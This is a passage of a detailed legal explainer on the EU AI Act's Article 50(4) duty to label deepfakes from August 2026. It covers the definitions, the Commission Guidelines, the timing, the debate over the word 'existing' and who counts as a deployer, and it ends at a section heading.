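# The EU duty to label deepfakes: Article 50(4) of the AI Act from August 2026

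## What does the duty require, and since when?

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50(4) of the AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689), the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, has required anyone who uses an AI system professionally to make or alter a deepfake to disclose that the content is artificial. The disclosure must be clear and made by the time a person first sees or hears the content. For example, a company that uses AI to clone a politician's voice, fits the voice to a video of a speech the politician never gave, and posts the result on its website must tell viewers that AI made or altered the video.

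The Act defines a deepfake (which it spells "deep fake") as an AI-made or AI-altered image, audio recording or video that resembles existing persons, objects, places, entities or events and would falsely appear authentic or truthful. The company in the example could hardly argue that its video falls outside this definition. The European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026), the main interpretive text on Article 50, include among their examples of deepfakes an AI-generated video of someone resembling a politician speaking before an audience. If the company leaves the label off, it risks a fine of up to €15 million, or more for a large firm.

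### The four duties of Article 50

The deepfake rule is one of four transparency duties that the Act divides between providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority, except for personal, non-professional activity. For example, a firm that sells a voice-cloning tool is a provider, and a company that uses the tool to make a video is a deployer.

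Article 50(1) requires providers to design chatbots and other AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI. The rule covers voice assistants, companion robots, and AI agents that make bookings or negotiate contracts, but not spam filters, because people do not converse with them. Providers can omit the notice where a reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect person would find it obvious that they are dealing with AI.

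Article 50(2) also requires providers of AI systems that generate or manipulate images, video, audio or text to mark the output in a machine-readable format, so that software can detect its artificial origin. The rule exempts standard editing and changes that do not substantially alter what the user put in. Removing red-eye from a photograph needs no mark, but replacing a face does. The European Commission's questions-and-answers page, *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, also excludes source code and short sequences of numbers, symbols or letters.

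Article 50(3) covers deployers of emotion recognition and biometric categorisation systems. Emotion recognition systems infer feelings or intentions from biometric data such as a face, while biometric categorisation systems use the same kind of data to sort people into groups. Anyone who runs such a system must tell the people exposed to it that it is in use. One of the Commission's examples is a notice at each entrance to an exhibition room where cameras assign visitors to age groups.

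Article 50(4) contains the deepfake duty and a related duty for certain AI-written texts. Like paragraphs 1 to 3, it has an exception for uses that the law permits for detecting or investigating crime.

Article 50(5) requires all this information to be clear and distinguishable, to reach people no later than their first interaction or exposure, and to meet applicable accessibility rules.

Several of these duties can apply to the same system. For example, the provider of a chatbot that draws pictures on request must make sure that users know they are talking to AI, and must mark the pictures. If an advertising agency uses the chatbot to produce a realistic picture of a celebrity, the agency must label that picture.

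### Why a mark cannot stand in for a label

The label required by Article 50(4) is a disclosure that people can see or hear without tools, such as a caption or a spoken notice. It is easy to confuse with the machine-readable mark required by Article 50(2), which also records that AI made something. That mark is a watermark, metadata or a similar signal that software detects and people ordinarily cannot perceive.

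A watermark that only a detector can read is not enough to meet the deployer's duty. Under paragraph 117 of the European Commission's Guidelines, people must be able to perceive and understand the disclosure without technical tools and without "performing dedicated actions". If a voice-cloning tool has already put such a watermark in a company's video, the company can't rely on it, since people scrolling past the video won't run it through a detector.

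That is the Commission's interpretation, but the Act's wording strongly supports it. Article 50(2) requires providers to mark output in a machine-readable format, while Article 50(4) requires deployers to "disclose" that the content is artificial, which recital 134, in the Act's explanatory preamble, describes as labelling the output. If the provider's mark also satisfied the deployer's duty, the first half of Article 50(4) would add almost nothing to Article 50(2), and courts are reluctant to read a provision in a way that deprives it of effect.

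A label cannot replace the mark either. If someone downloads a video and posts it elsewhere, a caption beside the original is lost, but a watermark in the file is more likely to remain. The Commission also expects that marks may help large platforms find AI-made content and add their own notices. The marking duty can apply even where the labelling duty does not. In the Commission's example, someone uses an AI tool to put deepfakes on a family Christmas card. The tool's provider must still mark the images, but the person who made the card does not have to label them, because the use is purely personal. A company that builds its own generator and makes deepfakes with it is both provider and deployer, so both duties apply to it.

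### What the duty is for

Recitals 132 to 136 set out the purpose of the transparency duties. According to the European Commission's summary, the duties should reduce the risks of impersonation, deception, misinformation, manipulation at scale and fraud, and limit the damage that artificial content can do to democratic processes and trust in society. They are meant to do this by telling people when AI has made content such as a video, so that they can decide what to make of it.

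Article 50(4) does not forbid anyone to make or publish a deepfake, and a label does not affect whether a deepfake is lawful under other rules. For example, a fake celebrity endorsement that breaks the rules on misleading advertising still breaks them when it is labelled. Under recital 137, compliance with Article 50 should not be treated as a sign that a system or its output is legal.

### The companion duty for text

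The second half of Article 50(4) requires deployers to disclose that AI generated or manipulated a text if they publish it to inform the public on matters of public interest. One of the Commission's examples is a weather service's AI-written storm warning on social media. The duty does not apply if someone holds editorial responsibility for publishing the text and either a person has reviewed it or an editor has exercised control over it. In the Commission's view, the reviewer has to check the substance and the facts, so a spell-check is not enough, and the duty applies again if AI substantively rewrites the text after the editor signs off. Deepfakes have no such exception, so an editor who approves a cloned voice still has to label it.

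### Which texts bind, and which only advise

At least three documents deal with the duty, and they differ in legal force. The AI Act is binding and, as an EU regulation, applies directly in every member state without national legislation. News coverage has not always made this clear. On the day the duty took effect, Euronews' *AI-generated label becomes mandatory in the EU for companies* (2026) described it as part of "an EU guideline" under which companies must label AI-generated content. The duty comes from the Act itself, and it covers deepfakes and certain texts, a much smaller class than all AI-generated content.

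The Commission's Guidelines interpret the Act and are issued under Article 96. In paragraph 5 of the Guidelines, the Commission acknowledges that they are non-binding and that only the Court of Justice of the European Union can give an authoritative interpretation. This matters because some of the Commission's readings go further than the words of the Act. For example, the definition of a deepfake refers to "existing" persons and things, and the Commission takes this to include ones that could plausibly exist. A court might not agree. The Act still requires member states to take the Guidelines into account when enforcing penalties, and a national authority that departed from them would probably need to explain why. The Commission calls the Guidelines a first interpretation, which it may amend or withdraw as experience and case law accumulate.

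The third document is the Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content (the Code), which sets out practical measures for marking and labelling. Independent experts drafted it, and companies may choose whether to sign it. According to the European Commission's press release *Commission publishes guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers* (2026), the Commission and the AI Board, a body of member-state representatives, have confirmed that the Code is an adequate way to demonstrate compliance. Supervisors will therefore focus on whether signatories carry out the measures they agreed to. Companies that do not sign must show compliance in some other way, and the Commission suggests that they compare their measures with the Code's and explain any gaps.

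The Commission calls adherence to the code a "legally certain" way of demonstrating compliance. The European Parliament and the Council of the European Union were more guarded in the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July 2026. According to recital 41, codes of this kind have "limited legal effect" and do not grant a presumption of conformity, so no authority or court has to assume that a signatory complies with the Act. The better view is that signing makes supervision easier and more predictable but leaves open whether a given label satisfies Article 50(4).

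### The dates

The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, with Article 50 due to apply two years later. Deployers therefore knew the duty was coming long before they knew how the Commission interpreted it. The Code appeared on 10 June 2026. The Guidelines followed on 20 July, less than a fortnight before the duty began to apply on 2 August, as the law firm Reed Smith's *Always read the label* points out.

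In the cover note to the Guidelines, *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026), the European Commission approved only the content of a draft. Formal adoption was to follow once all the translations were ready, and the Guidelines would be "applicable" only from then. The Commission's page for the Guidelines, last updated on 5 November 2026, now describes them as adopted and offers them in 23 of the EU's 24 official languages, but gives no separate date for the formal adoption. The date makes little difference to deployers, because the Guidelines are not binding even after adoption and the duty in the Act never depended on them.

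The Digital Omnibus on AI, or AI Omnibus, which amended the AI Act, entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before Article 50 began to apply, according to the law firm White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Among other things, it postponed the Act's requirements for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028. It did not postpone the deepfake duty, but someone who heard only that the EU had delayed the AI Act could easily have thought it did.

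The Omnibus did not postpone the duty to label deepfakes. It added one transitional rule for Article 50, now Article 111(4) of the Act, which gave providers whose generative systems were on the market before 2 August 2026 until 2 December 2026 to comply with the marking duty in Article 50(2). The European Parliament and Council justified the four months by the need to let these providers adapt without disrupting the market. Providers of newer systems had to mark their output from the day of launch. The duty to tell people they are dealing with a chatbot got no extension, even where the same system also generates images. Deployers, who must label deepfakes, got none either. *EU AI Act's Transparency Rules*, a summary by the law firm Morgan Lewis, states that the transition "does not postpone the deployer duties".

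For four months, until 2 December 2026, companies had to label deepfakes, but providers of older AI systems did not yet have to mark their output. A company that made a deepfake with an older image generator in September 2026 had to label the picture even if the provider had lawfully supplied the file without a mark. A ban on AI practices involving non-consensual intimate images and child sexual abuse material also took effect on 2 December, and labelling such material does not make it lawful.

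### Content made before 2 August 2026

The Act does not expressly address whether deployers must label deepfakes that they generated or manipulated before 2 August 2026 and that are still in circulation. In paragraph 154 of the Guidelines, the European Commission takes the position that they need not. It encourages them to label this older material anyway, within reason, but does not expect them to audit whole databases or alter packaging that has already gone to print.

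The rule is different for text. An AI-written text on a matter of public interest is exempt only if the deployer both generated and published it before 2 August. A text generated in July but published in September needs a disclosure, unless it qualifies for the human-review exception. The Commission's questions-and-answers page omits the publication condition and describes content generated before 2 August as exempt from retroactive labelling, so a publisher who read only that page could wrongly leave out the disclosure.

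The Commission gives no reason for the difference in paragraph 154, but the wording of Article 50(4) suggests one. The duty for text concerns text that someone publishes, so the date of publication is the natural one to use. The duty for deepfakes concerns the use of a system that generates or manipulates content, and its wording does not refer to publication.

For example, the company with the cloned politician might finish its video on 15 July 2026 and first post it on 10 September, five weeks after the duty began. On the Commission's reading, the company may post the video without a label because it was made before the duty began.

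The company cannot be certain of the exemption, which is in the Guidelines and not in the Act, and there is a respectable argument against it. Article 50(5) ties disclosure to a viewer's first exposure, which here happens in September for every viewer. In July 2026, the legislature also wrote a transitional rule for providers but not for deployers. In favor of the exemption, the company had finished using the AI system before the duty existed, and new obligations do not normally apply to finished conduct. The Commission's reading seems more natural, but only the Court of Justice can confirm it, and adding a caption is an easy way to avoid the risk. A company that relies on the exemption would at least want to keep proof of when it made the video.

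Suppose instead that on 1 September the company has the cloned voice re-record one sentence of the speech. The Commission does not discuss such a case, but its exemption covers only deepfakes "generated or manipulated before 2 August 2026", and the re-recording is a new manipulation, so the company should label the video. Or suppose that the company leaves the video alone and posts beneath it an AI-written commentary on the politician's tax plans, also dating from 15 July, which nobody has reviewed. The commentary needs a disclosure, although on the Commission's reading the fake speech above it still does not.

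## What counts as a deepfake?

The labelling duty covers only deepfakes, so a deployer first has to decide whether a picture, recording or video is one. In paragraphs 113 to 116 of the Guidelines, the European Commission breaks the definition in Article 3(60) of the AI Act into four criteria:

- the content appreciably resembles its subject;
- the subject is "existing";
- the subject is a person, object, place, entity or event;
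- the content would falsely appear to a person to be authentic or truthful.

Article 50(4) requires a label only if the content meets all four criteria, no matter how much AI was used to make it. The deployer assesses this case by case.

The legal meaning is much wider than the everyday one. As Reed Smith points out, people usually associate the word "deepfake" with impersonation, deception or malice, but the legal definition requires none of these.

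### Resemblance and subject matter

EU legislation describes deepfakes in slightly different words each time, which a post published by the University of Sydney criticises as likely to cause problems. For example, Article 3(60) uses "resembles", while recital 134 uses "appreciably resembles". The European Commission relies on the recital and asks for a high level of similarity between the content and its subject, including the subject's recognisable elements, but the two need not be identical. A synthetic video of a well-known newsreader can meet the criterion even if the hair colour is wrong, as long as the face or voice is distinctive enough to recognise.

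The Commission reads the list of subjects broadly. "Persons" includes digital replicas of real people, realistic avatars, and personal characteristics such as a voice or a way of performing. "Objects" are inanimate things, from buildings to consumer goods, "places" are realistic locations, and "events" are realistic scenes or situations. The Commission takes "entities" to mean animals and other non-human living things, although lawyers normally use the word for companies and other organisations. This makes little difference, since a video that fakes something a company did will nearly always show people, buildings or an event. The list seems to cover almost any realistic picture.

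The European Commission's *Draft of the guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations* (2026), published for consultation on 8 May, mentioned replicas and avatars only in a footnote, as things that "persons" could cover. The final version, from July, moves them into the main text and adds personal characteristics, so there is now little doubt that a cloned voice without a face can count as a deepfake.

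### Does the subject have to exist?

The Commission's most contestable step is its broad reading of the word "existing". In its view, the content need only resemble someone or something that exists, "can plausibly exist or could have plausibly existed". A photorealistic portrait of a woman who never existed can therefore be a deepfake. The Commission excludes subjects that defy physics or biology, such as dragons, elephants driving cars, or people flying without mechanical aids.

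In the Commission's view, the subject of a deepfake only has to be realistic. It bases this on the purpose of the duty, since content showing plausible but invented subjects can be a major source of deception, manipulation and disinformation. For example, a fake photograph of a burning refinery can frighten people even if the refinery does not exist.

Under the May draft's slightly different test, the subject had to be something that "can exist or could have existed in reality". The law firm Covington (2026) inferred that content need not resemble any real, recognisable person or thing. Another law firm, Greenberg Traurig, called the test an "expanded reading" in *Deepfakes, Chatbots, AI-Generated Text* (2026) and concluded that a fictitious but natural-looking person would count. The think tank Interface compared the Act's "existing" with the draft's "can exist" in its *Contribution to the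 European Commission's consultation on the draft guidelines* (2026), and pointed out that deployers would have to label any scene that could hypothetically be real.

In July the Commission kept the broad reading, explained why, and added the word "plausibly". The European Outdoor Group's *Commission publishes guidelines on transparency obligations* (2026), a trade association's comparison of the two versions, lists this as an expansion. The word seems to narrow the definition instead, because many things that can exist are not plausible. The Commission did widen the definition elsewhere in the same passage. The draft excluded fantastical subjects, whereas the final version excludes them only if they also "have no potential to mislead". Suppose a religious group publishes an AI-made video of its leader levitating. The video was not a deepfake under the draft, because people cannot levitate,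 but it might be one under the final text if followers are likely to believe it.

The Norwegian lawyer Eitrem had raised a textual objection to this in *Deep fakes in the AI Act* before the Guidelines appeared. Eitrem observed that Article 3(60) and recital 134 both put "existing" before the list of subjects, which suggests that content must resemble a specific person or thing that exists. If the legislature had wanted to cover realistic content in general, it could have written "natural" persons and objects. Eitrem took the failure to choose such an obvious wording as further evidence for the narrow reading, but also called the definition vague and hoped for clarification.

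The drafting history gives the objection some support. *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), a commentary on the Commission's original proposal, quotes a phrase that already contained the word "existing". The word survived three years of negotiation, so it is hard to dismiss as a slip. Breaching the duty also carries heavy fines, and a court may hesitate to read a word beyond its ordinary meaning against someone who faces a penalty.

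Academic writers had anticipated the problem, and the two who have discussed it most directly agree with the Commission's conclusion. Łabuz (2025) devoted a whole article, *A Teleological Interpretation of the Definition of DeepFakes*, to the word "existing", warning that a narrow reading could leave some synthetic media unlabelled. Łabuz proposed interpreting the definition by its purpose, so that it also covers content with no identifiable original. In *Deepfakes and Transparency Obligations*, Zolynski (2026) relied on the neighbouring word "events" to argue that a deepfake can depict a wholly invented person. People who fake an event usually depict something that never happened, so the legislature probably meant to include pure fabrications. Leaving them out would exempt a great deal of misleading content, which would fit badly with the Act's aim of limiting manipulation of the public.

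The argument from "events" is good, but it proves less than it might seem to. An AI-made video of an invented bombing in Vienna would count as a deepfake even on the narrow reading, because Vienna is an existing place. The two readings differ only when everything important in the content is invented.

A stronger argument for the Commission is that the narrow reading would be very hard to apply. Eitrem concedes that an artificial face may resemble a real person by chance, and a company that generates a face for its website cannot check it against eight billion others. To exclude chance resemblances, a court would have to ask whom the company meant to depict, but the definition does not mention intent. The list of subjects also supports the Commission's reading. *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* complained that the harm behind the provision was difficult to identify, since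 non-human entities do not need protection of their persona. But including objects and places makes sense if the provision protects viewers, and not the people or things depicted, because viewers can be fooled by an invented street as easily as by a fake of a real one.

The Commission's reading is also hard to apply in practice, because it tells deployers to judge resemblance by objectively comparing the content with its subject, and an invented subject gives them nothing to compare. Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026), in *Drowning in AI Slop*, had a similar problem when they applied the four criteria to posts on Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube. They could rarely match a post to a specific real subject, so they asked instead whether it realistically imitated a genuine recording. That is a sensible substitute, but it is close to asking whether the content looks authentic, which is a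 separate criterion. The Commission's reading also means that the word "existing" adds little to the definition, although courts generally assume that each word adds something. It mostly excludes things like dragons, which few people would take for real anyway.

The Commission's reading is more likely to prevail, because the Court of Justice gives weight to a law's purpose as well as its wording, but the question is still open. The Commission's list of deepfakes does little to settle it. One example in the draft was an image of "two professional footballers" in front of a building that resembles a stadium. In the final version they are "two real professional footballers", which makes the image a deepfake on either reading. None of the other examples clearly shows an invented subject.

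### Authentic, truthful, or neither

The remaining criterion is that the content would falsely appear to be authentic or truthful. According to the European Commission, content is authentic if it is what it purports to be in its source or the way it was made, for example a recording of a real person actually speaking. It is truthful if what it conveys is correct. The definition says "or", so a false appearance of either meets this criterion.

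One of the Commission's examples of a deepfake is a recording in which AI-cloned voices of a newspaper podcast's regular presenters discuss the news with a guest. The news may all be accurate, but the presenters never spoke the words, so the recording is not authentic. The same applies to a video in which a realistic avatar of a chief executive congratulates employees on the past year's results. The company has to label the video even if the figures are right and the chief executive approved every word. Reed Smith likewise says that synthetic voices may need a disclosure even if everyone involved has fully authorised their use. Consent matters under other laws, but it does not affect whether content is a deepfake.

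Truthfulness is more likely to matter by itself where viewers know that a picture is artificial but rely on it for the facts. In one of the Commission's examples of content that is not a deepfake, the presenter of a science programme walks across a mountainous region. An AI-manipulated animation behind the presenter shows the glaciers retreating from their historical to their current levels. The Commission does not explain why this is not a deepfake, but viewers presumably understand that they are watching an illustration, since no camera could have filmed a century of melting in a few seconds. If the animation showed twice as much melting as had occurred, it might falsely appear truthful even though nobody took it for footage. The Commission does not discuss that case, but such an animation could well count as a deepfake.

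Whether content is a deepfake does not depend on the deployer's intentions. The definition covers how content "would falsely appear", which the Commission treats as an objective question. Zolynski reached the same conclusion from the wording of the Act alone. A charity that generates a realistic image of a refugee camp to raise sympathy, without meaning to mislead anyone, is therefore treated the same as a propagandist who generates the same image. The Commission also distinguishes this criterion from deception in EU consumer law, so a company can make a deepfake without committing a misleading commercial practice.

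Photorealism makes an image or video more likely to be a deepfake, but it is not decisive. The Commission's image of a sphinx flying over the Eiffel Tower is not a deepfake, and a more realistic rendering would not make it one. Deployers have to assess the content as a whole, considering how closely it resembles its subject, what message it conveys, where and how people will see it, and what they will expect. A generated landscape behind real actors in a film may look exactly like a photograph, but cinema audiences do not expect the scenery to be real. By contrast, a cloned voice on a crackling telephone line can fool people even if it is crude. Where a film, game or satirical work does contain a deepfake, a lighter disclosure rule may apply.

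Content can count as a deepfake even if it is harmless and dull. The Commission includes a faked scene of two footballers standing in front of a building, for example. It tends to exclude content that nobody would mistake for a record of something real, such as a cartoon based on a picture of a historical event, or mice arguing in human language about cheese.

Most of this guidance on context is new. The Commission's May draft defined authenticity and truthfulness, set aside the deployer's intentions and then discussed the audience. It did not cover photorealism or settings where people do not expect the truth, and its examples did not include the chief executive or the glaciers. The European Outdoor Group reports that FESI, a trade federation, saw in the final version a "somehow positive evolution" towards how people perceive content and away from the mere use of AI. According to Reed Smith,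 the technology industry had hoped that the Commission would narrow the concept, but it did not. Both assessments are fair, because the range of possible subjects is as wide as before but a deployer now has more room to argue that its audience would not be misled.

### Whose impression counts?

A picture may fool one person and not another. Article 3(60) refers simply to "a person", and the European Commission rejects the average person as the standard. Deployers have to consider the range of people who may foreseeably see the content. If these include children, elderly people or others with little knowledge of AI, the content may count as a deepfake even if it would falsely appear authentic only to them. For chatbots, by contrast, Article 50(1) refers to someone who is reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect, which resembles the average consumer of EU consumer law.

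This makes the definition much stricter for content on open channels. A computer-graphics studio's followers might immediately recognise a street scene as generated, but if the studio posts the scene on a public social media account, it also has to consider users who have never heard of image generators. Writing about the draft, Greenberg Traurig advised deployers not to rely solely on their main audience's media literacy.

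The final Guidelines add a limit that was missing from the draft. Deployers do not have to consider whether third parties will share the content beyond the audience that deployers could reasonably foresee from the channels they chose. A company that shows a video only in a corporate newsletter or on the subscriber-only part of a website need not assume that the general public will see it. The law firm DLA Piper takes this to mean that deployers need not plan for viral redistribution by strangers (*Show your work*, 2026).

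Reed Smith notes that a deployer that designs content to be copied and shared can foresee a much wider audience. A short video made for TikTok is an obvious example. The firm advises businesses to record whom they meant to reach and through which channels. Using a closed channel does not make content exempt. The Commission treats the video of the chief executive's avatar as a deepfake even though it addresses only employees, because they too may believe that they are watching their boss.

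It is less clear how the audience test fits with the exclusion of impossible subjects. A four-year-old may well believe that mice can argue about cheese. DLA Piper explains the example by saying that the scenario is biologically impossible, which would exclude it whatever the audience believes. But the Commission now excludes such subjects only if they have no potential to mislead, and that depends on who is watching. Presumably the Commission does not regard belief in talking mice as the kind of deception the duty is meant to prevent, but it would have helped to say so.

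### Edits too small to matter

The definition also covers real content that someone has manipulated with AI. Much ordinary editing software now uses AI, so almost any professional photograph could need a label if every such edit counted. In paragraph 116, the European Commission therefore excludes changes to "insignificant substantive or technical aspects" of existing content, which have little effect on whether people think it authentic or truthful. Its examples include lighting adjustments, colour correction, noise reduction, file compression, cosmetic enhancements and removing a passer-by from the background. A radio station can likewise use AI to even out a broadcast's volume, as long as it does not alter the speakers' words or how they speak.

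No edit on the list is always harmless, because harm depends on how the edit affects viewers in the particular case. Suppose a photographer uses AI to remove a man from the edge of a picture. If the picture advertises a hotel, guests will not care whether he was there. If it is a news photograph of a police operation, he may have been a witness, an officer or a victim, and readers look at the photograph to find out who was there. The two edits may be technically identical, but only the edit to the news photograph changes what people believe about something that matters to them.

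The Commission similarly treats background edits differently in advertising and journalism. In product advertising, it accepts extending or even replacing the background for clearly aesthetic purposes, since this is likely to have only a minor effect on how people see the product. This does not extend to images that flatter the product itself or to synthetic influencers who promote it. In journalism, substantial AI editing of background details may affect whether people see the picture as authentic and truthful.

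The final text is somewhat more lenient towards news organisations than the draft. In the draft, the Commission wrote that substantive editing of the background in a journalistic image "likely" had a negative effect. It now writes that such editing "may" have one, and only if it goes beyond standard technical and editorial practices, which probably include brightening a dark corner.

Harder cases lie in between. Some phone cameras can combine several shots of a group so that everyone appears to be smiling at once. The people and the occasion are real, but the moment in the picture never happened. This looks like a cosmetic enhancement on a company's staff page, but in a news report about whether two rival ministers smiled at each other during a summit, it would alter the very thing being reported.

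### How predictable are the criteria?

The study by Rijsbosch and colleagues gives some idea of how the criteria work outside the Commission's examples. They drew a sample of 500 posts from 10,722 collected at the end of August 2026. Most of the sample came from searches for words such as "war", "police" and "storm", and the rest from searches for AI-related words. They judged 177 of the 500 posts to be wholly or partly generated or manipulated, and 75 of those to be deepfakes.

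More than half of the artificial posts therefore fell outside the definition. About a third of those were digital graphics such as infographics and illustrations, which failed nearly all the criteria. The others mostly failed because their subject was not "existing", even in the Commission's broad sense, or because they did not resemble a genuine recording. The study cannot show how often false appearance is the deciding criterion, because under its coding rules a post that failed any other criterion automatically failed that one too.

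When two researchers independently coded the same post, they agreed on whether it was a deepfake 84% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and has a maximum of 1, was 0.68. Agreement was lower on whether the subject was "existing" (81%, kappa 0.58) and on resemblance (78%, kappa 0.55). The researchers described the distinction as highly subjective, even though they had substantial experience of AI-generated content and a codebook they had revised several times, so a marketing team that reads the Guidelines once is unlikely to apply the definition more consistently.

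Some of the disagreement may come from the design of the study. The researchers examined platforms' duties under the Digital Services Act, which covers fakes made with any technique, though they thought AI had probably produced 72 of the 75 deepfakes. They judged each post as a viewer with low digital literacy would after seeing it once, and when in doubt they treated a criterion as met. They also had to guess how the posts were made, which a deployer would know. The study therefore did not count breaches of Article 50(4), and some of the people who posted the deepfakes were probably private individuals whom the duty does not cover.

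### A flood in an invented town

The Commission does not discuss the following hypothetical case. A local news site publishes an article about the growing risk of floods in its region. An editor uses an AI system to illustrate it with a photorealistic picture of a high street under a metre of brown water. Cars are floating past a bakery, and the sign on the railway station shows the name of a town that does not exist. The picture appears at the top of the article without a caption.

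Resemblance is hard to judge because there is no original high street to compare with the picture. The image passes if the test is whether it reproduces the characteristic features of a flooded town, or whether it imitates a genuine news photograph, as Rijsbosch and colleagues would ask.

The definition clearly covers this kind of subject, since the town is a place, the flood is an event, and the cars and buildings are objects.

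Whether the picture's subject is "existing" depends on which reading of the word is correct. On Eitrem's reading, neither the town nor the flood exists, so the picture is not a deepfake and the site can publish it without a label. On the Commission's reading, the picture meets the criterion because such a town can plausibly exist and floods like this one happen every year. If the editor had shown a flood in a real town nearby, the subject would count as existing on both readings.

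False appearance is easier to establish. The picture is not authentic, because no photographer took it, and not truthful, because no such flood occurred. A careful reader might look up the name on the station and find nothing, but the site is open to everyone, and its foreseeable readers include elderly residents who may worry about relatives nearby. People also expect a photograph at the top of a news article to show something that happened. The picture still meets this condition even though the article is accurate and the editor only wanted an illustration.

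On the Commission's reading, the news site has to label the picture, and the only serious argument against this depends on one disputed word. A site that relied on that argument would risk a fine and its readers' trust just to avoid adding a caption. The same picture might not need a label if it appeared only in a training exercise for flood engineers who knew that the town was fictional. They would not mistake it for a photograph of a real flood, and the organisers would not have to assume that an engineer would later post it online as news.

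## Who has to label, and who is exempt?

The deployer must label a deepfake. Whether someone has this duty usually depends only on whether they had authority over the AI system that made or altered the deepfake, and whether they were acting privately.

### What authority means

The Act does not define authority. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of certain AI systems*, it means taking responsibility for the decision to use a system and for how it is used, including the output, and does not require technical control. A retailer that decides to put a cloned voice in its radio advertisements and chooses what the voice will say has authority over the cloning tool, even if a supplier runs the software. The Commission added this point in July, together with a reference to corporate groups. A parent company that dictates how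 its subsidiaries use an image generator could therefore be a deployer even if it generates no images itself.

Employees are not separate deployers as long as they act under their employer's instructions and control. If an animator at an advertising company forgets the label, the company is responsible. The same applies to freelancers and contractors who operate the system on a company's behalf and under its responsibility and control.

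A freelancer who makes the decisions, however, is the deployer. If a magazine asks an illustrator for a picture of a harbour at dawn, and the illustrator alone decides to generate a photorealistic one with AI, the illustrator has authority over the system and is therefore its deployer. The law firm Peterka Partners warns that independent creators, influencers and consultants can be deployers if they use AI under their own responsibility.

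The Commission does not discuss employees who use AI against orders. If a newspaper bans image generators and a picture editor secretly uses one, the newspaper can argue that it never took responsibility for the decision to use it. But the newspaper published the picture as its own and could supervise the editor, so an authority would probably start with the newspaper.

### One commission, three answers

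In advertising, it can be hard to tell who has authority over the use of AI, because the company that pays for an advertisement rarely makes it. The European Commission added an example to the final Guidelines after the May draft. In it, a company that merely commissions an agency, "without taking decisions and exercising control over whether and how" the agency uses AI, is not a deployer.

Suppose a furniture maker hires an agency to produce a video in which a well-known actor walks through a showroom. The actor agrees but never visits the showroom. AI generates the whole performance, so the video is a deepfake.

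The duty falls on the agency alone if the furniture maker supplies only a script, a budget and a deadline and never asks about the method, while the agency decides to generate the actor because filming would cost too much. The Commission gives almost the same example. The law firm Travers Smith, in *Is it a bot?*, also concludes that the duty falls on the agency when it alone decides whether and how to use AI.

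The furniture maker alone has the duty to label if it runs the production and only borrows the agency's staff. In that case, its marketing team decides to use a digital replica, chooses the tool, and tells two of the agency's designers what to generate, shot by shot. The agency makes no decisions about AI, and the designers are contractors operating the system on the furniture maker's behalf.

Both companies may be deployers if they split the decisions. The furniture maker might allow AI-generated people but not AI-generated furniture, and approve the finished video, while the agency chooses the tools and decides how to use them day to day. *The new AI labelling rules for deployers in the advertising supply chain* (2026), by the law firm Lewis Silkin, describes a very similar arrangement and concludes that each company has authority in a different respect and that they are very likely jointly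 responsible for compliance. The Commission gives no example with two deployers, but the Act's definition doesn't limit a system to one.

It is less clear whether a client becomes a deployer just by approving the finished video. The law firm Mishcon de Reya, in *EU AI transparency rules* (2026), tells brands to expect this, because they usually have the final say over how an advertisement looks and how the agency produces it. The advice is prudent but goes a little further than the Commission's example, which depends on control over the use of AI. A client that rejects a video over the colour of a sofa has controlled the advertisement but not the use of AI. Approval looks more like authority over that use if the client knows that AI generated the actor and could have insisted on filming the real one.

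The Act has no rule for dividing the duty between two deployers. One label on the video would inform viewers, so the companies only have to agree who adds it. If neither adds it, an authority could presumably pursue both. A contract that makes the agency responsible may determine who bears the cost, but it cannot cancel a duty under the Act. Lewis Silkin and Mishcon de Reya both recommend deciding who is responsible for the label at the start of a campaign.

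Agencies will rarely escape the duty altogether. According to PPC Land's *Dutch trade body maps 4 AI disclosure triggers for ad agencies*, the association VIA Nederland told its industry in September 2026 that most creative agencies are deployers because they use existing tools such as Midjourney or Adobe Firefly. An agency that builds its own application on someone else's model may also become a provider. VIA Nederland offers no general test for this and tells agencies to assess each application separately.

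The agency remains responsible after it delivers a labelled file. The European Commission expects deployers in long production chains to take proportionate measures so that the label still reaches viewers, for example through contracts with distributors. Suppose the furniture maker leaves every decision about AI to the agency, then crops out the label before posting the video. The furniture maker is still not a deployer, because cropping the video gives it no authority over the AI system. A platform that only hosts the video is not a deployer either. Article 50(4) then binds only the agency, which would want its contract to forbid the client from removing the label.

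### Deployers outside the EU

Article 2(1) of the Act covers deployers based in the Union, and those based elsewhere if people use their AI system's output in the Union. The European Commission interprets this to mean that foreign deployers must label a deepfake if they foresee its use in the Union, because they direct or authorise distribution there or post it on the globally accessible internet. Under this reading, they need not label a deepfake that reaches the Union through channels they could not foresee and do not control.

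The European Commission's May draft only repeated the Act's condition that the output is used in the Union. That condition includes no foresight requirement, so the July test helps some foreign companies. A Canadian company now has a defence if a stranger forwards its internal video to a friend in Vienna. Lewis Silkin gives the similar example of a campaign aimed only at the UK that reaches the EU through private WhatsApp messages.

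The test is much harder to escape for anyone who publishes online. Taken literally, it covers a car dealer in Nebraska who posts a deepfake on a website to sell pick-up trucks to people nearby. A court might hesitate to apply it to the dealer, because recital 22 of the Act refers to output "intended" to be used in the Union, and the dealer doesn't intend that. But the law firm Bird & Bird, in *When marketing meets GenAI*, treats availability on the open internet as enough, and Reed Smith doubts that a business publishing for a global audience could claim that it could not have foreseen use in the EU.

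Whether the duty applies can therefore depend on the medium. In Mishcon de Reya's example, a British advertisement with a synthetic spokesperson runs on television, YouTube, social media and the brand's website. The television broadcast might stay within the UK, but viewers in the EU can watch the same video online. The firm doubts that advertisers can reliably block most online placements by country, and suggests labelling both versions to the EU standard.

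The Act covers deployers based in the Union wherever their output is used. On its wording, an agency in Lisbon has to label a deepfake it makes for a campaign shown only in Brazil, but a Brazilian competitor making the same video would not have to. The Commission does not comment on this result.

### The private citizen and the mayor

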